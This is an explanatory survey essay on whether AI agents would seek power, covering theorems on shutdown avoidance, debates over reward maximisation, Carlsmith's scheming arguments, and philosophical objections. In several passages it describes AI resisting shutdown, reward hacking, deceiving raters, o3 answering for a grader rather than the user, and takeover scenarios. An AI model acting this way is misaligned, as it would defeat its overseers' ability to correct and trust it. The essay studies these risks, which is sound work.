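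John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made a related criticism in a review published with *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. These models treat the state as a single undivided object, so they can't represent parts of the world, two agents wanting the same part, or something being a resource. Wentworth would look for the cause of convergence in the world's structure. In a strategy game with thousands of units and buildings, what happens much later depends mainly on a few resource counts, because players can rebuild everything else. Agents that want to affect the distant future will therefore compete for those few quantities, whatever they want to do with them.

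Turner told Wentworth, "You're right." The criticism shows what each of the two formal approaches lacks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a world with parts and resources but simply assume the resources, while Turner and his co-authors assume none and have theorems that can't be used to identify which features of a world would count as resources. Wentworth's suggestion also gives the horizon a more definite role than either approach does, since control over a few scarce quantities matters only to an agent whose goal is so far in the future that nothing else about the present will still matter by then.

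## From ideal optimisers to trained systems, 2022 to 2026

The theorems on POWER concern agents that follow the best possible policy. A trained neural network has learned from a limited number of attempts, has probably missed many good strategies, and may not be trying to maximise reward. Whether the argument about influence applies to such a network depends on what kind of goal, if any, training gives it, and on how long the training episodes last.

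### Redirecting an agent that is not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing one of its parameters can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. A parameter is any adjustable input to the decision, such as a reward function.

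One of their examples is a position in *Pac-Man* where the player can die by running into a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Suppose a dial with six settings controls the player. On setting 1 it runs into the ghost, and on settings 2 to 6 it goes for fruit. This player has no reward function and makes no plans, but turning the dial from 1 to any other setting redirects it from death to survival. Five of the six settings therefore lead to survival. A player that ran into the ghost on every setting would not be retargetable, because turning the dial would not change its behaviour.

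The general theorem works the same way. Suppose each setting that leads to type A outcomes has n counterparts that lead to type B outcomes, and no two settings share a counterpart. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. If an agent can reach the B outcomes only by staying alive or keeping its options open, most settings produce an agent that does so.

The theorem covers agents that maximise reward, some that learn by trial and error, and even an agent that picks an ending at random. The random agent survives two times out of three because two of the three endings involve surviving. An agent can therefore count as "seeking" survival under the theorem without having a goal that survival would serve.

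Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable. They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early game-playing system from DeepMind, could not get out of the first room, so no change to the rewards for collecting items would have sent it anywhere else. If a learner that could explore three more rooms stayed in the first, it would have to value the key there more than the sword further on, and swapping the two values would send it out for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that real-world agents will pass a similar point in capability, after which most reward functions will produce agents that seek power.

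The result also depends on what the parameter controls. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five possible actions. Suppose four were fatal. An agent that scored only its immediate actions would usually die, because its highest-scoring action would usually be fatal, but one that scored what it would see on the screen at step 1,000 would usually survive, because a living player can reach far more screens. The theorem therefore predicts power-seeking only for agents that choose actions by their later outcomes. Like the POWER theorems, it does not estimate which settings developers would use.

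### Goals that fit the training record

Training rules out many goals, since a system that pursued them would have scored badly. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what the remaining goals have in common. They assume the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. A goal is "training-compatible" if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for it.

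One example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. An agent could therefore earn the reward by aiming for either the coin or the end. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can accept shutdown or carry on. In their model, the shutdown state gives its reward only once, but the agent can return to some other states and collect their reward each time. If accepting shutdown is optimal under some goal compatible with the agent's training, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than any state the agent could visit often enough. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one of these other states creates a new goal, under which the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly and does better to carry on. The new goal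 fits the training record equally well, because neither state appeared in training.

If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, or at least 90 per cent for nine states.

The number of such states depends on the horizon. A state counts if the agent's visits to it, discounted for delay, add up to more than 1. Suppose that the agent would reach a state d steps later than it would have reached shutdown, and could then stay there for ever. The visits add up to γᵈ/(1 − γ), so the state counts when

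γᵈ > 1 − γ.

This holds for delays of up to 21 steps when γ = 0.9, 458 steps when γ = 0.99, and about 6,900 steps when γ = 0.999. For a myopic agent (γ = 0), no state counts, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold. Besides a learned goal and a high discount factor, they assume finitely many states and actions. They also assume no negative rewards, because an agent that lost a point at every step might score higher by being switched off. Another assumption is that the agent can never return from the new situation to any state it met in training. The warehouse program, for example, would have to be somewhere from which it could never get back to its shelves. Shutdown must also be new to the agent, so the theorem does not apply to a system whose training included being shut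 down.

The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones. These include every arbitrary way of assigning rewards to states the agent has never seen, and neural networks surely learn some of them far more readily than others. The theorem shows that a great many bad goals are compatible with good behaviour in training, but not how often a network would learn one.

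### Whether trained systems aim at reward

In May 2022, Turner wrote in the introduction to the thesis that unaligned AI had about a 70 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. *Reward is not the optimization target*, published two months later, argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it and does not usually become the system's goal.

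One argument for expecting reward maximisers rests on theorems that certain reinforcement learning algorithms eventually find an optimal policy. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than any real system could do. If a very rewarding drug existed on the other side of the world, such an algorithm would eventually send its agent there to take it. A real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so developers don't build agents that explore like this.

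Another argument is that training selects for high reward and should therefore produce systems that want it. Turner points out that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours a robot that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward.

Turner also uses instrumental convergence against the idea. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish may work out that pressing its own reward button would train it to care about the button instead. It would then clear less rubbish, so given its present goal, it should leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, notes in a footnote that the robot might still want to control the button to stop anyone from changing its values. If the essay is right, we can't assume,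 as the six-step argument does, that a trained system will maximise reward. But a system with some other long-range goal would have much the same reasons to seek influence.

This change of mind led Turner to add a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in May 2023. Turner still called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but considered it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do in training, and warned that it could harm readers' intuitions. Turner has also said that the theorems may still offer interesting insights into goals that a system represents internally and plans with, which is how Krakovna and Kramar use them.

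Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the opposing case in the same month as Turner's essay, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra imagines a company that trains one model on a very wide range of computer work and rewards it partly through human ratings. The raters make mistakes and may, for example, prefer a flattering account of a failed experiment to an honest one. A model that works out what the raters will reward and does it will outscore a model that is simply honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", and argues that a capable model that has learned to do this may eventually do best by taking control of the ratings.

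Turner and Cotra disagree about what accompanies reward. In Turner's example of the red object, reward and the goal always coincide, so training does not favour a system that tracks reward. In Cotra's example, they diverge whenever a rater errs, and the rating may be the only thing that successes across thousands of unrelated tasks have in common. Turner concedes part of this, writing that training on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, while strengthening the skills for each task only in its own setting.

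Turner returned to the question in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* because people had begun to cite newer models' cheating as a refutation. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended way to do the task. Turner distinguishes this from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, and notes that models had rarely pursued the signal itself. Turner counts 8 edits in 33,000 trials of an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards editing its own reward function.

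In the post, Turner also withdraws the essay's argument that a system early in reinforcement learning could not yet know about reward, since language models already know about it. Turner now thinks it more likely than in 2022 that a model will aim at reward, partly because of this knowledge and partly because models are trained on so many stories in which clever AIs do so. Turner also finds alignment much easier than expected in 2022. The prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning will not turn a model into a reward optimiser, unless someone sets out to make one, still stands in Turner's view.

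A model would count against that prediction only if it chose reward over finishing the task in more than 70 per cent of clear choices, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. No result so far meets the whole test, but the experiments on OpenAI's o3 come close to meeting part of it. Højmark and colleagues publish a transcript in which a user asks a late training version of o3 for an odd number, while a stray block of data mentions a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4.

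The broader measurements are more persuasive than that single, hand-picked example of reward without task completion. Training made o3 more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general. When Højmark and colleagues set two parties against each other and neither was the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favour also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. This suggests that reward hacking and responsiveness to graders can increase together.

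A comment on Turner's 2025 post proposes a middle position. It suggests that models like o3 "want" to solve the task as they understand it, and that their understanding is closer to what gets rewarded than to what the user meant. It adds that they would probably not seize the reward signal if they could, but that more training of the same kind might bring them closer to doing so. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses "fitness-seeking" for all motives that centre on doing well in training and evaluation. Redwood describes the misconduct of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly of this type.

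Members of this family differ in their horizons. One system might care only about the return on its present action, and another about its score for the whole episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that the first kind may be less likely to attempt a takeover, although both would usually behave the same and be equally useful. If so, the argument requires evidence about how far ahead a model looks, as well as evidence that it aims at its score.

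### Power in text games

A system can also learn to gain power without aiming at reward or planning far ahead, if gaining power leads to higher reward during training. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023), an early experiment on this by Alexander Pan and colleagues, introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text adventure games with more than half a million scenes. The player reads a scene, chooses from a list of actions, and scores points for achievements set by the game's writers. Pan and colleagues used language models to label the scenes for gains in power, harm to others and breaches of ethical rules.

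Pan and colleagues found that an agent trained by reinforcement learning to score points was less averse to power and did more harm than one that chose its actions at random. They also found that simple measures, such as telling a language model to behave ethically, reduced the harm.

The experiment is more than three years old, and its agents were far weaker than current ones. Its results also depend on what the games reward, and writers of adventure stories often reward ambition. The results fit Turner's account as well as Cotra's, like the manipulation that Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned, and agents could produce them without caring about anything after the game ends.

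### Goals that reach past the episode

Developers usually use "episode" for a natural unit such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes this from the incentivised episode, the period whose consequences affect the training updates. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, its incentivised episode cannot be longer than six months, because nothing that happens later can change the model. It may be much shorter than that, but still longer than the unit developers have in mind, as when Krueger and colleagues' supposedly myopic learners came to cooperate with their future selves.

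Some ways of handling reward could accidentally lengthen a model's time horizon. For example, if developers sometimes edit the rewards for old episodes, a model might come to care that nobody ever changes the reward stored for its own episode. It would then have a reason to protect that database entry indefinitely.

How far ahead a system's goal extends determines which plans can serve it. Carlsmith supposes that at least six months must pass before any AI could seize control of its reward. A system that cares only about reward within a shorter episode then has no reason to work towards such a takeover. If it learned that other systems were planning one, and telling people would earn it more reward, it would have a reason to do so. A system with a goal that extends beyond the episode might start preparing for a takeover at once.

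Training can produce a system that cares about what happens after the incentivised episode, even though it does not directly reward this. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within the ten minutes or over all time. Both goals lead to the same behaviour and the same reward, as long as the model has no chance to give up coins during the episode for more coins afterwards. Similarly, evolution has been running for only a few billion years, yet some people care about what will happen in a trillion years.

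A model may even have to learn a time limit separately from the goal itself. "Solve this problem" is a simpler goal than "solve this problem within five minutes, and after that stop caring whether anyone solves it". Models may also not represent time limits in calendar time. A digital assistant might learn that it has about 100 clicks to finish a job, and it is unclear how that limit would apply once the assistant understood dates and could work for months.

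Training penalises a longer-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward in the episode. Carlsmith's example is a model that has five minutes to work on a problem and spends them writing a passionate letter urging the world to solve it during the next century. The letter might offer the best chance of an eventual solution, but it earns no reward, so training would push the model away from such behaviour. Developers could deliberately create more situations like this.

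The penalty disappears if the model understands that it is in training and scores well now so that it can pursue its longer-term goal later. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes a far-sighted policy that does this. According to the paper, the high scores would reinforce the goal that motivated them. Carlsmith also considers a more direct route, in which training moves a model towards long-term goals because they make it try harder to score well.

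These arguments are about what training could produce, and none establishes how often it does. The coin example works because the two goals never conflict during training. In a long project they would conflict often, since a system could nearly always neglect today's work to prepare for next year's, and it would lose reward each time it did.

### How long training episodes last

In June 2026, Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of general AI at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he found the arguments for catastrophic misalignment suggestive but not compelling. He agreed that developers might accidentally train models to deceive them. But he said they would not run reinforcement learning over "one-year trajectories", and might do so over "a week or a month at most". On this argument, the natural prediction is a model that grabs whatever reward it can get within about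 a week, whereas taking over the world would require a goal with a much longer horizon.

Shah called it plausible that deception learned on short tasks would carry over to long ones, but said one should not expect this by default.

In the written summary of the episode, Wiblin, the interviewer, states Shah's figure more strongly than Shah did. He writes that developers run reinforcement learning "over a week at most" for now, which reads as a report of current practice. In the interview, Shah gave a rough guess about what developers would do.

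The next month, OpenAI wrote that the actions of its long-running models "may unfold autonomously over hours, days, or even weeks". This describes how long the models work, and a model can work for longer than any episode in its training. One reader asked whether OpenAI was already training on episodes longer than a week. It may have been, but confirming this would require figures for episode length, which developers seldom publish.

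A computer program can take many steps in a week. In the warehouse example, a detour of 50 steps that doubled the reward was worthwhile over any horizon longer than 100 steps. If each step takes a day, 100 steps take more than three months, so training on week-long episodes would never reward the detour. If each step takes an hour, they take just over four days, so the same training could reward it. An agent that operates a computer may take a step every few seconds, so obtaining a password or more computing power could increase its total reward within an hour. Shah's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a model will pursue ambitions that take years to fulfil, but a much weaker reason to expect that it won't use other people's servers without permission.

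An argument published in May 2026 predicts that the pressure towards longer horizons will grow. It starts from the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The text is already written, so the model gains nothing by changing what comes next or by acquiring computers that would help it predict. A model at this stage can imitate a power-seeking character, but its training gives it no reason of its own to seek power. (Training does push the network to do some calculation early that will help with later words, as Carlsmith notes, but this preparation stays inside the network and leaves the text as it was.)

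Reinforcement learning credits an action with the later reward it helped to produce. Over short tasks, most of the credit goes to actions that are good in themselves. Over long tasks, more of it goes to actions that put the system in a better position, and the system learns to judge its actions by the eventual outcome. According to the argument, how far this goes depends on the share of training spent on reinforcement learning, the length of the tasks, and how much general problem-solving they require. A system trained far enough this way would plan for outcomes across many kinds of work, and so would have the usual reasons to seek power.

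The same argument allows that the risk may be delayed. Models are first trained on prediction, which seems to shape them more strongly than reinforcement learning does, and a model can do well at most tasks while playing a helpful character. Some reinforcement learning may therefore be safe. But systems that plan for distant outcomes would be useful for making money and for AI research, so a company that chose not to build them could lose its lead to one that did.

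The weakest step in the argument is from training on long tasks to seeking power in general. A model trained on month-long software projects would learn to secure access, computing time and people's cooperation early, because these help it finish within the month. Securing more of these than it was given is already influence beyond the task. Longer episodes do not settle whether the model would also seek such things after the project ended, which is the problem of the gold coins again. But they make that question matter less, because a model that optimised only for reward within a year-long episode could still benefit from most of the plans that a week-long episode rules out.

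## Objections to the argument and replies, 2023 to 2026

Even an agent that plans years ahead may not seek power. From 2023, several philosophers accepted, for the sake of argument, Omohundro and Bostrom's assumption of capable agents with long-range goals. Most of their objections challenge the inference from "power would be useful to this agent" to "this agent will try to get power".

### What an agent with random desires would choose

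In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose intelligence gives no clue to what it wants. Gallow treats Sia's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, then asks what a perfectly rational Sia would probably do.

Each way the world could turn out (a "world") has a number measuring how well it would satisfy Sia. We don't know these numbers, but our expected value is the same for every world, and each number is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it. Learning one world's number gives us no information about another's. Sia picks the act with the highest expected satisfaction.

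When there are only two acts to choose from, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. If we knew nothing about the warehouse program's goals, it would be as likely to choose direct work as the purchasing budget.

With three or more acts, a bias appears. Suppose acts A and B each lead to one known world, while act C leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. The expected satisfaction from C is an average of four numbers, and an average tends to lie nearer the middle than a single number does. C is therefore less likely than A or B to be either the best act or the worst. If the numbers follow a bell curve, C is best about 28 per cent of the time, and A and B about 36 per cent each. Gallow proves that with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being best, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

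Gallow's hypothetical agent, Sia, leans towards acts that leave less to chance, but this is not a bias towards survival or self-improvement. Self-improvement can leave more to chance, because an agent that improves its own mind can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. Gallow adds that if Sia is new and disruptive, protecting its life may also leave more to chance than ending it.

Two more biases appear when one choice leads to another. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of the paper, describes a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. If there are ten prizes and Sia has to take one, nine of its ten possible plans begin by waiting, so it waits on the first day with probability 0.9. This holds for an agent that sticks to its plan, but an agent that reconsiders at every step is harder to analyse.

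The prize game resembles the POWER theorems, in which keeping options open is usually optimal. But an act that gives Sia more choices later often makes the outcome less predictable too, and the two biases then favour different acts. When a reader raised such a case, Gallow replied, "I've no idea which of these biases will win out".

The remaining bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose Sia will choose between X and Y, and can first change its desires so that it will choose X. If it already prefers X, the change makes no difference. If it prefers Y, it should refuse the change. If the two preferences are equally likely and Sia settles ties by tossing a coin, it will keep its desires three times out of four.

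In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader replied that this is a dispute about the word "goal". The reader was worried about an AI that cares about something as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. A person like that cares about the murders themselves, including any he might commit after a change of heart, so he has a reason to prevent the change.

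The weak point in Gallow's argument is the assumption that how much Sia values one world is independent of how much it values any other. Under this assumption, Sia could love a world in which it ships a thousand orders and hate an otherwise identical world in which it rents a second computer to ship them. Gallow has a reason to treat these as separate worlds, since Sia might care how it spends its time. But an agent that had learned to care about orders would presumably value both worlds about equally, and would judge the computer by how much it helped to ship orders.

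Gallow accepts that the choice of probability distribution is the place to object, but asks critics which one they would use instead. This is a fair question, and answering it would require facts about how people train systems and what those systems learn. Gallow's results defeat the argument that ignorance of an agent's goals is enough to predict that it will seek resources, but they are not evidence that trained agents won't seek them.

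### Wanting power and wanting it enough

Gallow also argues that agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would be valuable to have, as Bostrom's thesis infers. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become one, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing new technology first would only delay the milk. The 50-step detour is another case where, over a short horizon, power would be valuable to have but not worth pursuing.

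Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds a question about degree. He separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Power would increase many agents' chances of achieving their goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

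Arguments for catastrophe need claim 3, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation states, which can seek power without destroying all their rivals, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

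The objection is strong against any argument that moves straight from claim 1 to claim 3. It has less force against a reward maximiser in the full sense, which has no separate concern for fairness to weigh against reward. It also matters how much weight the other values carry. Suppose the warehouse program dislikes deceiving its managers, and that the dislike is equivalent to a single loss of 100 points. If the detour succeeds with probability 0.6 and failure ends all reward, the detour now wins when

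1.2(H − 50) − 100 > H
H > 800.

Without the dislike of deception, getting the budget is the agent's better option at any horizon longer than 300 steps. A dislike with a fixed weight therefore protects people less from an agent with a long horizon than from one with a short horizon. A flat refusal to deceive would protect them at any horizon, if it covered every way of getting the budget.

### Whether misalignment fills the gap

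Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, considers an informal argument for claim 3. The first premise is that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that people would not want them to have. The second is that such agents would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

Thorstad replies that both premises must use "misaligned" in the same sense. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned in a weak sense. That sense makes the first premise easy to accept but does not support the second, which requires an agent that gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or that could value some other goal so highly that enough of it would outweigh disempowerment.

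Defenders of the argument describe two ways a system could come to pursue the wrong goal. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as in Stuart Russell's story of a machine that gives everyone tumours to test cancer cures quickly. Or a system may learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. One agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys as well, and collected them while ignoring the chests.

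Thorstad thinks such cases depend on very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He adds that no known example of a badly learned goal comes close to what claim 3 requires.

GPT-4o's answer is evidence that it understands the moral question, but only weak evidence about what would motivate it to act. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation in the 2024 paper. OpenAI withdrew one version of the same model for flattery, and the late training version of o3 usually broke its promise when it believed the grader would reward that, though it surely knew what a promise is. However, flattery and broken promises are small wrongs compared with disempowering humanity,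 and inferring a risk of the larger wrong from them requires a further argument.

### Thorstad's challenges to the theorems

The 2024 paper also lists general challenges to the power-seeking theorems, and the 2026 paper concentrates on Turner and colleagues' results. One objection is that the theorems support the wrong premise. They show that agents would often keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but Thorstad argues that shutdown avoidance matters mainly as a reply to people who say we could switch off an AI that tried to take over. On this view, it would explain why an attempted takeover is hard to stop, but not why we should expect an attempt.

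This reading is narrower than the theorems, which cover agents with any reward function. An agent that resists shutdown is in conflict with its operators even if it had no earlier plan to harm them. Thorstad is right, though, that the conflict could stay small, since an agent might hide a copy of itself and do nothing else.

Thorstad calls another challenge "threat durability". Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If an agent maximising average reward could settle in any of 9 states outside Dreamland or 991 inside it, and the rewards were independent and identically distributed, Dreamland would hold the best state for 99.1 per cent of reward functions. The reasoning that predicts shutdown avoidance would then also predict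 that most agents go to Dreamland.

Defenders of the theorems can accept this, which would mean there is an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. Thorstad sympathises with the second reply, but points out that it means no longer counting states to predict behaviour.

Turner's reply to the puzzle about action logs suggests an answer to Thorstad's Dreamland example. An agent that only wants to ship orders doesn't care whether it counts sheep or goats. So if we consider only goals about the warehouse, Dreamland is no better than shutdown, however many states it has. This preserves the prediction by adding an assumption about what agents care about, and Thorstad's example shows that the theorems need that assumption.

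Thorstad's most basic objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. An agent with those two values swapped would rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, three-quarters of the possible rearrangements would favour a crime. Yet having more crimes available doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, and he does not think he avoided being a criminal by luck.

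Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers this objection, because it rearranges only the rewards for states that the agent never met in training. Thorstad learned about robbery and old ladies as he grew up, whereas an agent might learn nothing in training about a chance to copy itself to another company's computers. But the theorem assumes that the agent chooses at random among the goals compatible with its training, and a system that had learned something general about theft from millions of documents would not do that.

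Thorstad makes a related complaint that the theorems show what could happen if designers used no judgement in choosing a reward function, when we want to know what happens if fallible people do use judgement. He also describes a "wise fool" problem, in which a theorist imagines an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but models its mind with simple reinforcement learning. This second objection is less convincing, because a Markov decision process describes the agent's options and rewards without limiting how much reasoning the agent uses to find its policy. It can therefore represent a clever planner even if it is a poor model of what the agent values.

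### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, aims to defend what is true in the thesis. Earlier theorems relied on the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards, or that the world consists of regions with resources. Tarsney drops both assumptions and uses finite decision trees, in which an agent passes through a series of choices and chance events to one of at least three possible final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. A position in the tree is more powerful if it lets the agent choose from a larger set of lotteries.

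A utility function scores the outcomes, and the agent maximises expected utility. To represent ignorance of its goals, Tarsney draws the utility function from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged.
- No range of utility functions has zero probability.
- The agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

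Unlike Gallow, Tarsney allows the utilities of different outcomes to be related.

Suppose a ranking puts position A above position B, and an agent with a random utility function must choose between them. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose A as B under every distribution that meets the three conditions. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose A under every such distribution, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses A with probability 1.

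Whether power is convergent depends on what makes one set of lotteries larger than another. In the simplest case, A offers every lottery that B does and at least one more. Power in this sense is strictly convergent, because some agents prefer the extra lottery to all the others and no agent is worse off for having it. It isn't absolutely convergent, because other agents have no use for it.

The strongest result uses a stricter definition, which requires that A let the agent take any lottery B offers and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers some outcome to another can then always do slightly better in A, so it chooses A with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power might have roughly this effect.

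Both definitions require A to offer everything B does, which is rare in real choices. A looser definition requires this only after relabelling outcomes, as the POWER theorems do, but power is then only weakly convergent. In Tarsney's counterexample, B offers one lottery, with a probability of 1/2 for the first outcome, 1/3 for the second and 1/6 for the third. A offers a choice between two lotteries. One swaps the first two probabilities, and the other gives 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. A has more options, but every agent that prefers the first outcome to the second chooses B, so a random agent is as likely to choose B as A.

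Tarsney obtains strict convergence again by combining relabelling with the requirement that the agent can improve on every lottery.

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its value trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends at no cost, it is worth having only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney grants that the proofs of the first two results are elementary, but points out that the results also imply what agents will risk for power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.5 from its present position and 0.8 from a more powerful one, while a failed attempt to gain power brings 0. It should make the attempt if the probability of failure is below 37.5 per cent. When power is absolutely convergent, the agent would always accept some risk, however small, to get it.

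The framework also covers some items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it had died, so survival adds options without removing any. Free information works the same way, because an agent can ignore it. In practice, surviving and getting information both use resources, so the simple definitions no longer apply.

### Two options that power cannot rank

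Ranking every pair of positions would make the thesis far more useful for prediction, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent. The proof compares two positions, a veto and a boost. In a lottery that awards one of four prizes, an agent with the veto strikes out one prize, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. An agent with the boost raises one prize's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with 1/6.

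An agent that is easy to please gives three of the prizes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. If it uses the veto to remove the bad prize, it is certain to get a good one, so its expected utility is 1. The boost gives it only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please values one prize at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with the boost.

So neither position gives more power in a sense that predicts what agents will choose. Agents that are mostly hard to please will usually choose the boost, and agents that are mostly easy to please will usually choose the veto, so ranking either position higher gives the wrong prediction for one of these groups. Ranking them as equal doesn't predict either group's choice.

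Tarsney considers one natural measure of power: the highest probability the agent can give each event, averaged over all possible events. The veto and the boost both score about 0.65 on this measure, though nearly every agent in either group would clearly prefer one to the other.

A little algebra shows that the veto is better when the two middle utilities add up to more than the best and worst together. If all four utilities are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, this happens exactly half the time. To predict the agent's choice better than chance, we need to know something about what it wants.

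The kind of outside influence a program would seek also depends on its goal. A warehouse program whose goal is met on almost any ordinary day would seek protection against a fire or a strike, while one whose goal is met only on record days would seek money to expand. Someone who didn't know which program they had could predict that it would seek influence, but not which kind.

### Absolute power and what remains open

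The problem largely disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. In the prize example, suppose the agent is offered the power to give its chosen prize a probability of 0.97, with 0.01 for each of the others. The hard-to-please agent's chance of getting a prize it wants rises from 0.5 with the boost to 0.97. The easy-to-please agent's chance would be 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it already has with the veto, so it should turn the offer down.

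This matches Tarsney's conclusion. Most agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power will be tempted to seek it, unless their prospects are already excellent or the downsides are very large. In a world with many rivals, where no agent can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous, the thesis may be of little use for predicting what agents will do. The chance of success therefore affects both whether an attempt is worthwhile and whether we can tell what an agent wants without knowing its goals.

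Tarsney's model has no discount factor, so a delay doesn't reduce an outcome's value to the agent unless the description of the outcome includes the delay. Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it most favours power-seeking by agents with very long horizons.

Tarsney also leaves open whether one agent's power comes at the expense of another's. In his example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that each could have any topping just by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way, but he doesn't prove when agents would aim to disempower others.

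The argument also does not cover agents that care about their own actions as well as outcomes. An agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power would refuse it even when it was useful, so no kind of power could be absolutely convergent. Tarsney suspects that weaker forms of convergence might still hold, because without any information about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers do have information, however, and can try to train agents to be averse to seeking power.

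### Whether the concept is too unclear to use

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, posted in October, Arepo (2026) argues that people have used "instrumental convergence" so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction, and that its definition probably can't be fixed. Arepo adds that sweeping predictions made before there is any evidence have a poor record, yet forecasts of AI takeover still rely heavily on this one. Under Arepo's best guess at what the thesis did predict, it is a poor model of how AI systems behave. Arepo, who disclaims expertise, would replace it with a framework closer to the evidence.

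The criticism fairly applies to much informal usage. Bostrom refers to "a wide range of final goals" without specifying how wide the range is or how to count the goals, and the answer depends on the counting method. Gallow's method makes either of any two acts equally likely to be chosen, while the POWER theorems favour the act that keeps more options open. Anyone who says only that power is instrumentally convergent could mean something trivially true or something false in many cases.

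"Unfixable" is too strong, however. Tarsney gives three exact definitions and proves which kinds of power satisfy each. His results are meaningful, but they are too weak to support the conclusion that people wanted.

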